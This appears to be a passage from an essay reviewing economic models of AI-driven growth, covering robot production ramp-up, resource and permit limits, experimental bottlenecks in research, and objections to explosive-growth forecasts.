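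Binder's detailed model of the transition, in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, follows almost the same pattern. It holds American consumption at its present level and measures the size of the economy by energy production. If factories keep their present hours, energy production takes 4.3 years to double, then 1.9 years to double again, then 1.5. Running everything around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but construction delays and some growth in consumption bring it back to four or five years. Machinery and metal production double within months because they are a small enough part of the economy for other industries to supply them easily. Scrapping shops and houses for parts would save a few months at most.

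The number of robots can grow much faster than the economy at first. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, twice as fast as in Binder's fully automated economy, because its few manufacturers can buy motors and metal from industries thousands of times their size. Production can no longer grow this fast once they need a large share of what those industries make. Until then, a short robot doubling time also doesn't imply fast growth in total output. Davidson and Hadshar point out in a footnote that people will far outnumber robots early in the transition, so doubling the robots adds little.

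### What companies could make by 2030

Denain and Rivière estimate robot production in this early period directly. They suppose that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027 and ask how many robots companies could be making three years later. In their scenario, human managers and workers run the expansion, and robots don't help to build robots.

One estimate of future robot production is based on how much faster output grew during past surges in demand. American output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the annual growth factor rose 2.2-fold. In the cases considered most comparable to robots, it rose 1.4-fold to 2.2-fold. Other cases fall outside this range. Synthetic rubber went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, while the war in Ukraine raised the growth factor for small piloted drones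 only about 1.2-fold. Applying the range of 1.4 to 2.2 to robots gives 10 million to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

Denain and Rivière then lower this estimate to account for constraints on factories and parts. A robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting a Western car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. That estimate assumes that Agility Robotics' factory, which currently makes at most 500 humanoids a year, will reach 60% of its target of 10,000.

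Reducers would be the first parts to run out. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for force, and a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Six of these are planetary reducers, the type used in thighs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, would also run out at 500,000. Torque sensors and precise position encoders would run out at 1.25 million humanoids and servo motors at about 4.5 million, even if no other industry bought any. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful.

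At the current pace, humanoid production would reach the reducer limit in 2028. But making reducers doesn't require clean rooms or the precision of chipmaking, and Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged. Warehouse robots can use simple grippers, but a robot plumber might need dexterous hands, which could triple the number of reducers required.

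| Robot type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly rate clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Plausible or ambitious | Hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

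The world also made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 570,000 robotic arms. Denain and Rivière don't give the same breakdown for these, but their doubling time of 10 to 16 months for mature robot types during a surge implies production of roughly 3 million to 8 million arms a year by the end of 2030. This figure may matter as much as the one for humanoids, because Binder expects an automated economy to use factory arms and self-driving excavators more than humanoids.

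### From 50,000 robots to 100 million

The world has about 3.6 billion workers. If each robot replaces four of them, as Binder assumes, 100 million robots could do the work of 400 million workers, or about one-ninth of the total.

Manufacturers had made around 50,000 humanoids of the current generation by the middle of 2026, though counts vary. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year, about four times as many as a year earlier. This is almost exactly what Denain and Rivière's trend predicts. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) covers an industry report that gives a much higher figure for China alone, but even starting with twice as many robots would save only one doubling.

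Going from 50,000 robots to 100 million takes 11 doublings. It takes a little over four if the starting point is instead the 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, a figure from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

| Assumed growth | Starting point | Time to 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots increase by 9% a year, as in 2025 | 5 million industrial robots | 35 years |
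| Humanoids keep doubling every six months | 50,000 humanoids | 5.5 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar, doubling every year | 50,000 humanoids | 11 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar, with the pace doubling after every three doublings | 50,000 humanoids | 5.5 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar, doubling every year | 5 million industrial robots | 4.3 years |
| Binder's transition model, factories running around the clock | US economy with almost no robots | 6 to 7 years |
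| Denain and Rivière's 5–10 million a year after three years, then output doubling yearly | 200,000 humanoids a year | 6 to 7 years |

Most of these paths take between 4 and 11 years to reach 100 million robots. Binder's figure is a rough reading of a model in which the number of robots passes 20 million around year four and then doubles about once a year. The model covers only the United States, so the world as a whole could get there sooner. The last row extends Denain and Rivière's estimate beyond 2030 on the assumption that robots by then help to build robots. If output instead stayed at 7 million a year, reaching 100 million would take more than 16 years.

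The table also leaves out wear, and none of the production forecasts accounts for how long a robot lasts. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that a robot working day and night lasts three years. A fleet of 100 million would then need 33 million replacements a year, more than three times the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for 2030. A robot's working life therefore matters nearly as much as the speed of the ramp-up.

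Todd is more optimistic about production. The world's car factories turn out about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year. If half of that capacity went to 80-kilogram robots instead, they would make nearly a billion a year, which Todd thinks might be possible in under five years. But this estimate is based on weight and doesn't account for the supply of parts. A billion humanoids of Denain and Rivière's design would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current production. Todd acknowledges that some other part could become the bottleneck, and estimates that without car factories, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year.

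### Energy, minerals, land and permits

Running the robots takes little energy. Binder assumes one kilowatt each, so 100 million would need 100 gigawatts, the output of about 100 large power stations. Building an economy around them takes far more energy, and power generation is the slowest of the important industries to expand. Davidson and Hadshar also regard energy as the final limit on the number of robots, but they think world energy use could grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold before reaching that limit.

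Oil is the only resource Binder expects to run short. About 1,500 billion barrels remain, and building an economy five times the present size by current methods would take 2,500 billion or more. Switching to electricity avoids the shortage but raises equipment costs. With factories running around the clock, the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 17 with nuclear power, or 18 with solar panels and batteries. Binder's allowance for doubled mining costs covers only part of that slowdown, so the combined estimates in the earlier table are somewhat optimistic for an economy without fossil fuels.

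Minerals have less effect, since mining is only about 1% of output and iron and aluminium are abundant. Of the common metals, copper is in the shortest supply. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains 0.5% today, and in an economy ten times as large it might contain 0.15%. Mining a ton of copper would then take over three times as much equipment. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and also in motors if they are made somewhat bulkier. Dysprosium, a rare metal used in the strongest heat-resistant magnets, is harder to replace, because magnets without rare earths are about a tenth as strong. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by about two percentage points over the first several doublings. Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that materials will be the bottleneck but call for more research. Denain and Rivière study finished parts, which would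 probably run short well before the ores do.

Land hardly matters for the robot factories, since the 20 that Denain and Rivière describe would together have about ten square kilometres of floor space. Binder's model counts buildings and equipment but doesn't include land as a separate input. Land would matter at the upper limit that Davidson and Hadshar consider, where robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth. To supply that much energy, solar panels that convert a fifth of sunlight into electricity would have to cover a quarter of the planet's surface, an area nearly as large as all its land.

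Permits are harder to include in these calculations. Binder's fastest estimates exclude all regulatory delays, as well as waiting lists for turbines and transformers, on the grounds that a backlog isn't part of the time it takes to build something. That is reasonable for a long-run growth rate, but a company that needs a transformer in the first year still has to wait for it. Davidson and Hadshar leave open whether people will choose to automate physical work fully. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, because factories would move wherever governments allowed them. In an economy that doubles every year, a country that starts two years earlier has four times the production, so other governments would be under heavy pressure to follow.

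## Research that has to wait for experiments

Binder's factories make machines that engineers already know how to build. But better robots, cheaper chips and new drugs need research, which involves waiting for results. People often confuse two reasons why researchers might still have to wait even if AI did all the thinking.

In AI research, experiments run on computers. To test a new training method, a company has to train a model with it on a limited number of chips, but the company can relieve this shortage by buying more. Experiments in laboratories, factories and clinics take as long as cells take to grow, gearboxes to wear out or patients to respond to treatment. A bigger budget pays for more of these experiments at once but usually can't make any of them faster.

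### How the models combine thinking with equipment

Economists represent both limits with a research production function, which gives the rate of progress from the thinking and equipment that go into research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI algorithms (∝ means "is proportional to"):

Ȧ ∝ A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and Ȧ is how fast it improves. K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking, by people or AI. The exponent φ determines whether progress makes further improvements easier or harder to find, and λ again allows for duplicated work. F is a CES function, like the one for output, with elasticity of substitution σ. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of computing power. If σ is below 1, the available computing power sets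 a ceiling on F, however much thinking AI supplies.

Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, so L grows with A. With σ above 1, this loop can speed up without limit on a fixed stock of chips if φ + λ exceeds 1, which earlier research suggests is possible. With σ below 1, φ alone would have to exceed 1. That would imply explosive progress even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

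In Davidson's takeoff model, research on chips needs equipment because engineers have to test materials and new designs. He caps the speed of this research at about 100 times today's rate and assumes equipment does 30% of the work, which together imply a ρ of about −0.26. With that ρ, 100 times as much thinking speeds research up only 13-fold, and 10,000 times as much gets it less than halfway to the cap. The amount of AI therefore matters for a long time, as well as the equipment. A 13-fold speed-up would still be very valuable, because Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar.

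Equipment's 30% share is uncertain too. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, labour receives 65% to perhaps 90% of research spending, but those data cover research in general. If equipment's share were only 10% and ρ stayed the same, the ceiling would be nearly 7,000 times.

In Davidson's model of software research, computing power takes the place of equipment. It is measured as physical computation, without adjusting for better algorithms. An improved algorithm therefore lets a company run more AI researchers on its existing chips but doesn't let them run more experiments.

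Davidson's model leaves out AI's contribution to all other technology. He expects this contribution to matter less at first than AI's direct work in production, because doubling the inputs to production doubles output immediately, while doubling research inputs only doubles the rate of improvement.

*GATE* combines thinking and equipment into a single input, money. Doubling the research budget for chips multiplies their rate of improvement by 2^λ, whether the money pays for engineers, AI or test equipment. Epoch AI suggests that users who expect human researchers to be a bottleneck choose a lower λ. A lower λ makes every extra dollar less productive, but it doesn't set a limit on progress that only more experiments could raise.

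Epoch AI's GATE model leaves out laboratory experiments, because chips and software are the only technologies that improve in it. It therefore can't show slow trials delaying a new drug or battery. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has left out AI's effect on general productivity, which is among the effects economists discuss most. Including this effect could make growth accelerate so sharply that the model's planner would face unbounded future consumption, which would make the model hard to solve. Epoch AI would then probably have to add limits on energy, heat and raw materials.

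### Whether thinking can replace computing power

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies could easily use computing power in place of researchers, they should have bought far more of it per employee, and σ measures how strongly they responded to the change in relative cost.

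The first version of the estimate uses computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, so thinking and computing power are good substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run on models as large as its largest. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so more thinking is useless without more experiments.

The results differ because the largest training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so an experiment at the frontier became more expensive even as a unit of computation became cheaper relative to a researcher. In both versions, companies shifted their spending towards computing. This suggests that they substituted computing for researchers if its price had fallen, but that they couldn't do without it if its price had risen.

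Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ for computing power | σ for frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

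They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, in the range where computing power limits progress. Both that estimate and the 1.49 for the years since 2020 are within the margin of error of 1. The evidence for easy substitution is therefore weaker than it looks from the headline figure.

The second column has a more basic problem, because companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assume it is always one third of what companies use for training, the ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

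Which version is more accurate depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If the predictions are good, a clever researcher can avoid most of the large runs. The Transformer is a mixed example, since small experiments showed it was better than the older design but greatly understated its advantage in larger runs.

Work from 2026 hasn't resolved the disagreement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, distinguish computing power for experiments from computing power for training and for running AI researchers. A shortage of any of these could slow progress. They calculate that AI progress would accelerate on its own if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual productivity gain per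 point has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, though it has been rising. A shortage of experiments would lower it. They ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between people, data, experiments and running AI, so that real data can replace the assumed one third. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental computing power out of its model.

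### Measuring the choice of experiments

A more direct approach is to let AI choose experiments and measure how much computation it saves. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, did this with eight unpublished AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one in every trial, coded and ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the AI's attempts with the best human attempt at each problem, drawn from 24 experts who worked under the same conditions.

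The experts needed 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model would therefore need about 17 hours of experiments to match what an expert achieved in 40. Since December 2025, this advantage has doubled about every three months among leading models.

AI shortened the experimental work in this test by choosing better experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer this kind of substitution from company budgets. But the problems had quick feedback and fitted on a single chip, so the test can't show whether good judgement can replace frontier-sized experiments. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computation used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration, which is much slower than the improvement in how fast they reach a given result.

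Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. This assumes that the trend continues and applies to research inside the leading AI companies.

### Decades of biology in a few years

Biology is a harder test because its experiments can't run on chips. The best-known optimistic argument is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He expects powerful AI to produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He describes this AI as something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could also direct laboratory robots or tell human scientists which experiments to run.

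Amodei accepts that experiments are slow. Cell cultures take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and human studies can take decades. He suggests considering the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task. More intelligence may help little when something else is scarce, just as more pilots help little in an air force with too few planes.

Amodei believes the returns to intelligence are high in biology because more than half of the field's progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than patient searching. Many could also have been made sooner. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. Most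 of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once. Amodei therefore expects at least ten times as many a year.

This argument relies on hindsight. CRISPR looks like a missed opportunity because it worked, but the argument leaves out the neglected ideas that would have failed, and AI would have to spend laboratory time testing some of those too.

Amodei argues that researchers have to repeat some experiments a minimum number of times, each taking a minimum time, to learn what they can't work out by reasoning alone. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

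Amodei expects clinical trials to take less time than they do now, because much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work, whose small benefits take large studies to detect. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks that a pace of about a year per drug is compatible with his forecast if each drug needs only a few attempts. Drugs against ageing are harder to test because their effects take decades to appear. He hopes AI will develop better tests for them in cells, animals or simulations.

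### A project that is 30% experiments

A simple example shows what a tenfold speed-up requires. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 30 of them waiting for experiments and 70 spent on thinking, such as planning and analysis. If AI does the thinking instantly, the project takes 30 weeks and is 3.3 times as fast. The reasoning is the same as for robotics research. If h is the share of time spent on experiments and AI makes the rest s times as fast, the speed-up is:

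1 / ( h + (1−h)/s )

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Choosing better experiments raises the limit by reducing the 30 weeks:

| Speed of thinking | Same experiments, 30 weeks | Half as many, 15 weeks | 2.3 times fewer, as in *TasteVal*, 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 2.7 times | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| Instant | 3.3 times | 6.7 times | 7.7 times |

Once AI thinks ten times as fast, halving the number of experiments helps more than making the thinking instant. Even if thinking took no time, a tenfold overall speed-up would require cutting the experiments to ten weeks. The last column is only an illustration for physical science, because the figure of 2.3 comes from experiments on computers.

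Running experiments side by side could also save time. If the 30 weeks consist of five six-week experiments that don't depend on one another, the laboratory can run them all at once and finish in six weeks. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, the laboratory can save time only by skipping some.

Faster thinking speeds up research less when experiments take longer. If a drug project spends 80% of its time on experiments, instant thinking would make it only 1.25 times as fast. If the number of experiments needed also fell by a factor of 2.3, the project would be 2.9 times as fast.

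Amodei's forecast could still be right despite this arithmetic because it concerns the number of discoveries a year. A field could make ten times as many discoveries without any single project being ten times as fast, if it ran enough projects at once. But if each project still needed the same experiments, the field would need ten times the laboratory capacity, which would take physical work to build and staff.

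### Research tasks that AI can't do

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates the limits from how research money is spent. (He isn't the Jones of the weak-link models.) His production function treats research as a collection of tasks done by people or by machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. Laboratories shift their budgets to whichever tasks hold them back. With ρ = −1, his results reduce to a short formula for the largest possible speed-up:

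1/s²

Here s is the share of today's research spending that goes to tasks AI doesn't improve. About two thirds of research spending pays for people and one third for everything else. The first four rows below are Jones's own examples, and the last two apply the same formula to cases where laboratory equipment stays as it is:

| Tasks at which AI becomes unlimited | Spending on the remaining tasks (s) | Largest speed-up |
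|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do | 5/6 | 1.4 times |
| Everything machines do | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| Everything machines do and a quarter of what people do | 1/2 | 4 times |
| Everything machines do and 90% of what people do | 1/15 | 225 times |
| Three quarters of what people do, no equipment | 1/2 | 4 times |
| Everything people do, no equipment | 1/3 | 9 times |

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. At ρ = −1, progress can't become ten times as fast until AI takes over about half of researchers' tasks. If more than half of those tasks can't be done on a computer, Amodei's "country of geniuses" can't produce a tenfold speedup. Jones therefore expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design but possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

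The value of ρ comes from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found negative values across hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median of about −1. But that study compared research teams with different members, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also points out that computers can do statistical calculations in a minute that would take him a lifetime, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly as fast. This is good evidence of bottlenecks, but it may overstate them, because without computers progress might have slowed as the easier questions ran out.

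The formula also overstates the speed-up when the bottleneck is time. The square arises partly because a laboratory that no longer pays for thinking can buy more equipment, but the money can't give a cell culture extra weeks in the same way. For a share of 30%, Jones's formula allows an 11-fold speed-up, compared with 3.3-fold under Amdahl's law.

Over a longer period, both calculations may be too pessimistic because they hold the remaining tasks fixed. Amodei expects AI to work around many of them, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. But Jones notes that each advance makes the next one harder, both in computer chips and in most economic growth, so an initial burst of progress would partly fade.

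The last two rows of the table illustrate how research might change when the physical lag ends. Suppose a quarter of what researchers do is manual, such as handling samples. As long as AI can do only the other three quarters, research can become at most four times as fast. Once robots can do the manual quarter too, the limit rises to nine times as fast, even with the same laboratory equipment.

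## The case for explosive growth and the physical objections to it

The case for explosive growth describes an economy in which machines can do all the work people are now paid to do, so no human task limits output. Erdil and Besiroglu give the fullest review of the arguments for and against it. Davidson (2021) had already presented much of their case in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy on whether 30% growth is plausible this century.

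### Labour that money can buy

Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people invest part of what they produce. Until about 1880 labour was too, since a richer economy could feed more people, and more people had more ideas. As a result, growth sped up over thousands of years. World growth took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and about 500 more to reach 3%. Then families in rich countries began having fewer children as incomes rose, and growth there settled at about 2% a year per person. Davidson acknowledges that the data from before 1500 are poor, and that growth may instead have risen in a single step around the Industrial Revolution.

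AI could make labour accumulable again. The argument has three premises:

1. AI can replace human labour in nearly every task.
2. People can invest output to get more AI labour, just as they invest in machines.
3. Doubling every input at least doubles output. A company can build a copy of its factory and staff it the same way, and it doesn't have to invent its designs a second time.

Physical automation is part of the first premise. To illustrate it, Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do anything a human labourer can do, for less money. Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI that can flexibly substitute for human workers across the economy. Both therefore start with capable robots and do not explain how long it takes to get them.

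### From the premises to a growth rate

In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, technology stands still:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

L is the number of workers, human or AI, and K is the stock of other capital. If L is fixed, doubling K raises output by only 23%, so each new machine adds less than the last and growth fades. If investors can double L as well, output doubles, and the next dollar they invest adds as much as the one before. The economy can then keep growing at a constant rate. With American data and the best split of investment between AI workers and other capital, that rate is:

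g ≈ 1,262 × s / c^0.7

Here s is the share of output that people reinvest, and c is the cost in dollars of an AI that does one person's work. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at $15,000, from the price of AI chips and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. If people reinvest 20% of output, which is normal for Western countries, the economy grows at 30% a year.

Adding research can make growth accelerate. Suppose doubling all the accumulable inputs to production multiplies output by 2^d, and the same doubling of research inputs eventually multiplies productivity by 2^r. Growth keeps speeding up if:

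r + d > 1

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated r at about 0.32 for the United States, and this estimate already allows for ideas getting harder to find. If AI can replace all labour, d should be about 1, well above the 0.68 that the condition requires.

### The price of a body

The $15,000 pays for computation and nothing else. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they leave out robots and mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs about $100,000. Adding robots to c shows how much this matters:

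| Robot | Robot cost per worker replaced | Growth if people reinvest 20% | Share they must reinvest for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in the review | $0 | 30% | 20% |
| $30,000, replaces four workers | $7,500 | 23% | 26% |
| $100,000, replaces four workers | $25,000 | 15% | 40% |
| $100,000, replaces one worker | $100,000 | 7% | 83% |

The second row uses Binder's assumptions about robots. All the rows with robots are somewhat too pessimistic, because they assume that all work, including accounting, requires a robot body. Cheaper chips would help, but even if computation were free, growth would reach only 21% with the $100,000 robot that replaces four workers, compared with 49% with the $30,000 one. The calculation also ignores wear. Erdil and Besiroglu work out that if equipment loses about 30% of its value a year, people would have to reinvest 40% of output instead of 20%. A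 robot that lasts three years wears out about that fast.

They expect robots to get cheaper as production grows, but list the cost of robots with adequate motor control as an open question. It is one of the few open questions they think an in-depth study could answer.

### Physical tasks that take too long

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth. One objection is that some tasks might take so much longer to automate than others that the gains arrive too slowly. They give general-purpose robotics as an example and call it one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth. They still rate the objection "unlikely" to succeed, which on their scale means a probability of 10% to 33%.

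Their first answer is that even the largest plausible gap in training compute, about ten orders of magnitude, would take at most 30 to 40 years to cross. But if full automation raises output 10,000-fold, as in their example, spreading that rise evenly over 35 years gives growth of almost exactly 30% a year, so their slowest case is on the borderline of explosive growth. The estimate also covers only the delay in compute, not the time needed to build robots.

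Their second answer is that automating the last tasks raises output the most, so growth would be very fast near the end even if automation proceeded steadily. Suppose AI is unlimited, ρ is −1 and machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year. Output grows by 2% in the first year. It grows by 23% in the year when the share of tasks left to people falls from 10% to 9%, and it quadruples when that share falls from 2% to 1%.

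This works only if automation continues until every task is automated. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that handling objects takes up 36% of American working time. If those are the last 36% of tasks to be automated, growth is still below 6% a year when automation reaches them, and automation then stops until robots are ready. A physical lag would therefore postpone explosive growth, not prevent it, and could make it more sudden when it came.

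### Capital, land and energy

Output might also run into a shortage of something that investment can't quickly supply. Erdil and Besiroglu first estimate the chance of this from history. Growth has accelerated by about one and a half orders of magnitude since the first farming societies, and one serious bottleneck has appeared in that time, when population stopped keeping up. From this they calculate a 40% chance that another appears before growth rises tenfold. They lower the figure after looking at specific resources, and again settle on "unlikely".

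They estimate that land and energy would allow output to grow about a hundredfold with no gains in efficiency. Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million habitable square kilometres, and sunlight supplies about a thousand times as much energy as people use. They conclude that explosive growth is possible if full automation takes 20 years or less. But a hundredfold rise over 20 years is only 26% a year, so the limit is nearer 17 or 18 years. They consider it "very unlikely", meaning a 1% to 10% chance, that fundamental laws of physics would prevent explosive growth this century.

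A resource can slow growth before it runs out. Trammell and Korinek model this by adding a fixed factor, such as land, whose owners always receive the same share of income. In the long run, output grows at the rate of technological progress divided by that share. Owners of natural resources receive less than 5% of income today, so technological progress of 1% a year would still allow output to grow 20% a year. But if other inputs can't easily replace the resource, its share rises as everything else becomes abundant, and growth slows.

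The argument about capital rests partly on China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and came near 15% in single years. Explosive growth would require only twice that peak rate, and AI could help build the new capital. Binder's calculation that a fully automated economy could double in about a year is better evidence, because it counts the machines each industry needs. Like the review, it assumes that robots already work.

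### Slow construction

Erdil and Besiroglu test the effect of construction delays by letting investment respond gradually when people save more. In their main example, growth falls to about 60% of its original rate, and they conclude that the effect can safely be ignored.

That may be safe if growth would otherwise be far above 30%, but their calculation only just reaches that threshold. If investment takes about two years to cover half the distance to a new level, growth falls from 30% to 19%. Getting back to 30% would require reinvesting 38% of output. East Asian countries have saved that much, so the delay alone doesn't rule out explosive growth, but the delay and the cost of robots together make it considerably harder to reach.

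### Slow experiments

The review doesn't separately discuss experiments that take a long time. The closest objection it covers is that research may be harder than expected. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because an expanding AI workforce could produce such growth without any technological progress. That argument doesn't apply before good robots exist, since inventing them requires research.

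Davidson's list of possible bottlenecks includes physical experiments, transporting materials and regulation. He puts the chance that any of them would prevent 30% growth at less than half, but says he spent very little time on the question. His reasons are general. For example, the incentive to remove bottlenecks would be enormous, and only one country would need to remove them.

Besiroglu gives a more specific answer in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy published a few months before the review. He says engineers could launch tens or hundreds of different rocket designs at about the same time, instead of launching one, watching it explode and redesigning it for the following year. They could also design more informative experiments and replace some with simulations. Simulations and better-designed experiments would help even during a physical lag, but launching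 a hundred rockets at once would help less, because someone has to build them and the economy would be short of capacity for physical work.

### Adding up the objections

If the nine objections were independent, taking the middle of each probability range would leave only about a 24% chance of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu instead put the chance at "about as likely as not", or 33% to 66%, given AI that can do most or all tasks. They argue that the objections are likely to succeed or fail together, because AI that is good enough at solving problems to get around one bottleneck can probably get around others.

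That seems reasonable for shortages that better designs can fix, such as a scarce metal. It is less convincing for waiting times, because even a very capable AI has to wait for a factory to be built. In any case, the estimate applies only once AI can do most or all tasks, so it has little bearing on a period when robots lag behind.

### If AI automates only cognitive work

The same equations can describe an economy in which AI does all the cognitive work and the number of human hands stays fixed. Physical labour then takes the place of land as the factor that investors can't expand. Pay-weighted estimates of its share of American work ran from 30% to 54%. Since labour as a whole receives 70% of income in the review's model, the hands receive 21% to 38%:

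| Physical share of pay | Returns to everything else (d) | r + d | Growth from 1% technological progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| 46% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 3.1% |
| 54% | 0.62 | 0.94 | 2.6% |

The last column uses Trammell and Korinek's formula and holds technological progress at 1%, with no speedup from AI. At the low end of the range, growth could still accelerate with people doing all the physical work, but at the high end it couldn't. But the table assumes the physical share of income stays constant. If cognitive and physical work complement each other, that share rises as AI becomes abundant, and even an economy that starts in the top row eventually drops below the threshold.

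Without technological progress, adding AI workers would raise output only until physical labour limited it, producing a one-time rise in the level of output rather than lasting faster growth. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss this as the weakest of their arguments for explosive growth, and they use favourable numbers. They consider 25% a large share of tasks to remain unautomated, and Besiroglu told Clancy in their debate that bottlenecks would have to cover about that much to defeat the argument. Physical work makes up well over 25% of tasks for as long as the lag in automating it lasts.

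The level effect could still produce explosive growth if it came quickly. For growth to average 30% a year until output reached the earlier ceilings for ρ = −0.5, output would have to rise 37-fold within about 14 years if physical work is 30% of the economy, or sixfold within about seven years if it is 54%.

Automating research might raise long-run growth less than one would expect. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which AI does all the research but production still needs people. In the long run, growth per person rises only from about a third of the rate of population growth to half of it. Progress could be much faster for a while first, and they think the most important result of that burst might be machines that can do everything else. Davidson relies on the same point in answering economists who doubt that automated research would be enough. If only cognitive work is automated,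 the case for lasting explosive growth depends mostly on how soon AI researchers can produce good robots.

### Replies to the review

Clancy and Besiroglu used "explosive growth" to mean at least ten times the past century's growth rate for a decade or more. Clancy put the chance of this at 10% to 20%, even if AI could do most or all human tasks. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", rather than one decisive obstacle, to slow AI's spread. Most tasks involve the physical world, and robots that can do them aren't guaranteed. Even a capable robot might have to learn a job at the pace of a human apprentice if the work produces data only that fast.

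Besiroglu replied that cheap knowledge work would make manufacturing and construction relatively more expensive, so investors would concentrate on automating them. Clancy agreed about the incentive, but pointed out that it has existed for a century without speeding up growth. The difference this time would be that AI could expand the supply of researchers far faster than universities can. More researchers would help with inventing robots, but much less with collecting data from jobs that no robot yet does.

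The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the most direct reply to the review, disputes the third premise. It argues that growth models are extremely sensitive to returns to scale, and that growth eventually fades if returns are even slightly below constant. This is a fair criticism of long-run forecasts, but Trammell and Korinek's formula shows that growth can still be very fast when the fixed factor has a small share of income. The criticism is stronger when the fixed factor is human manual labor.

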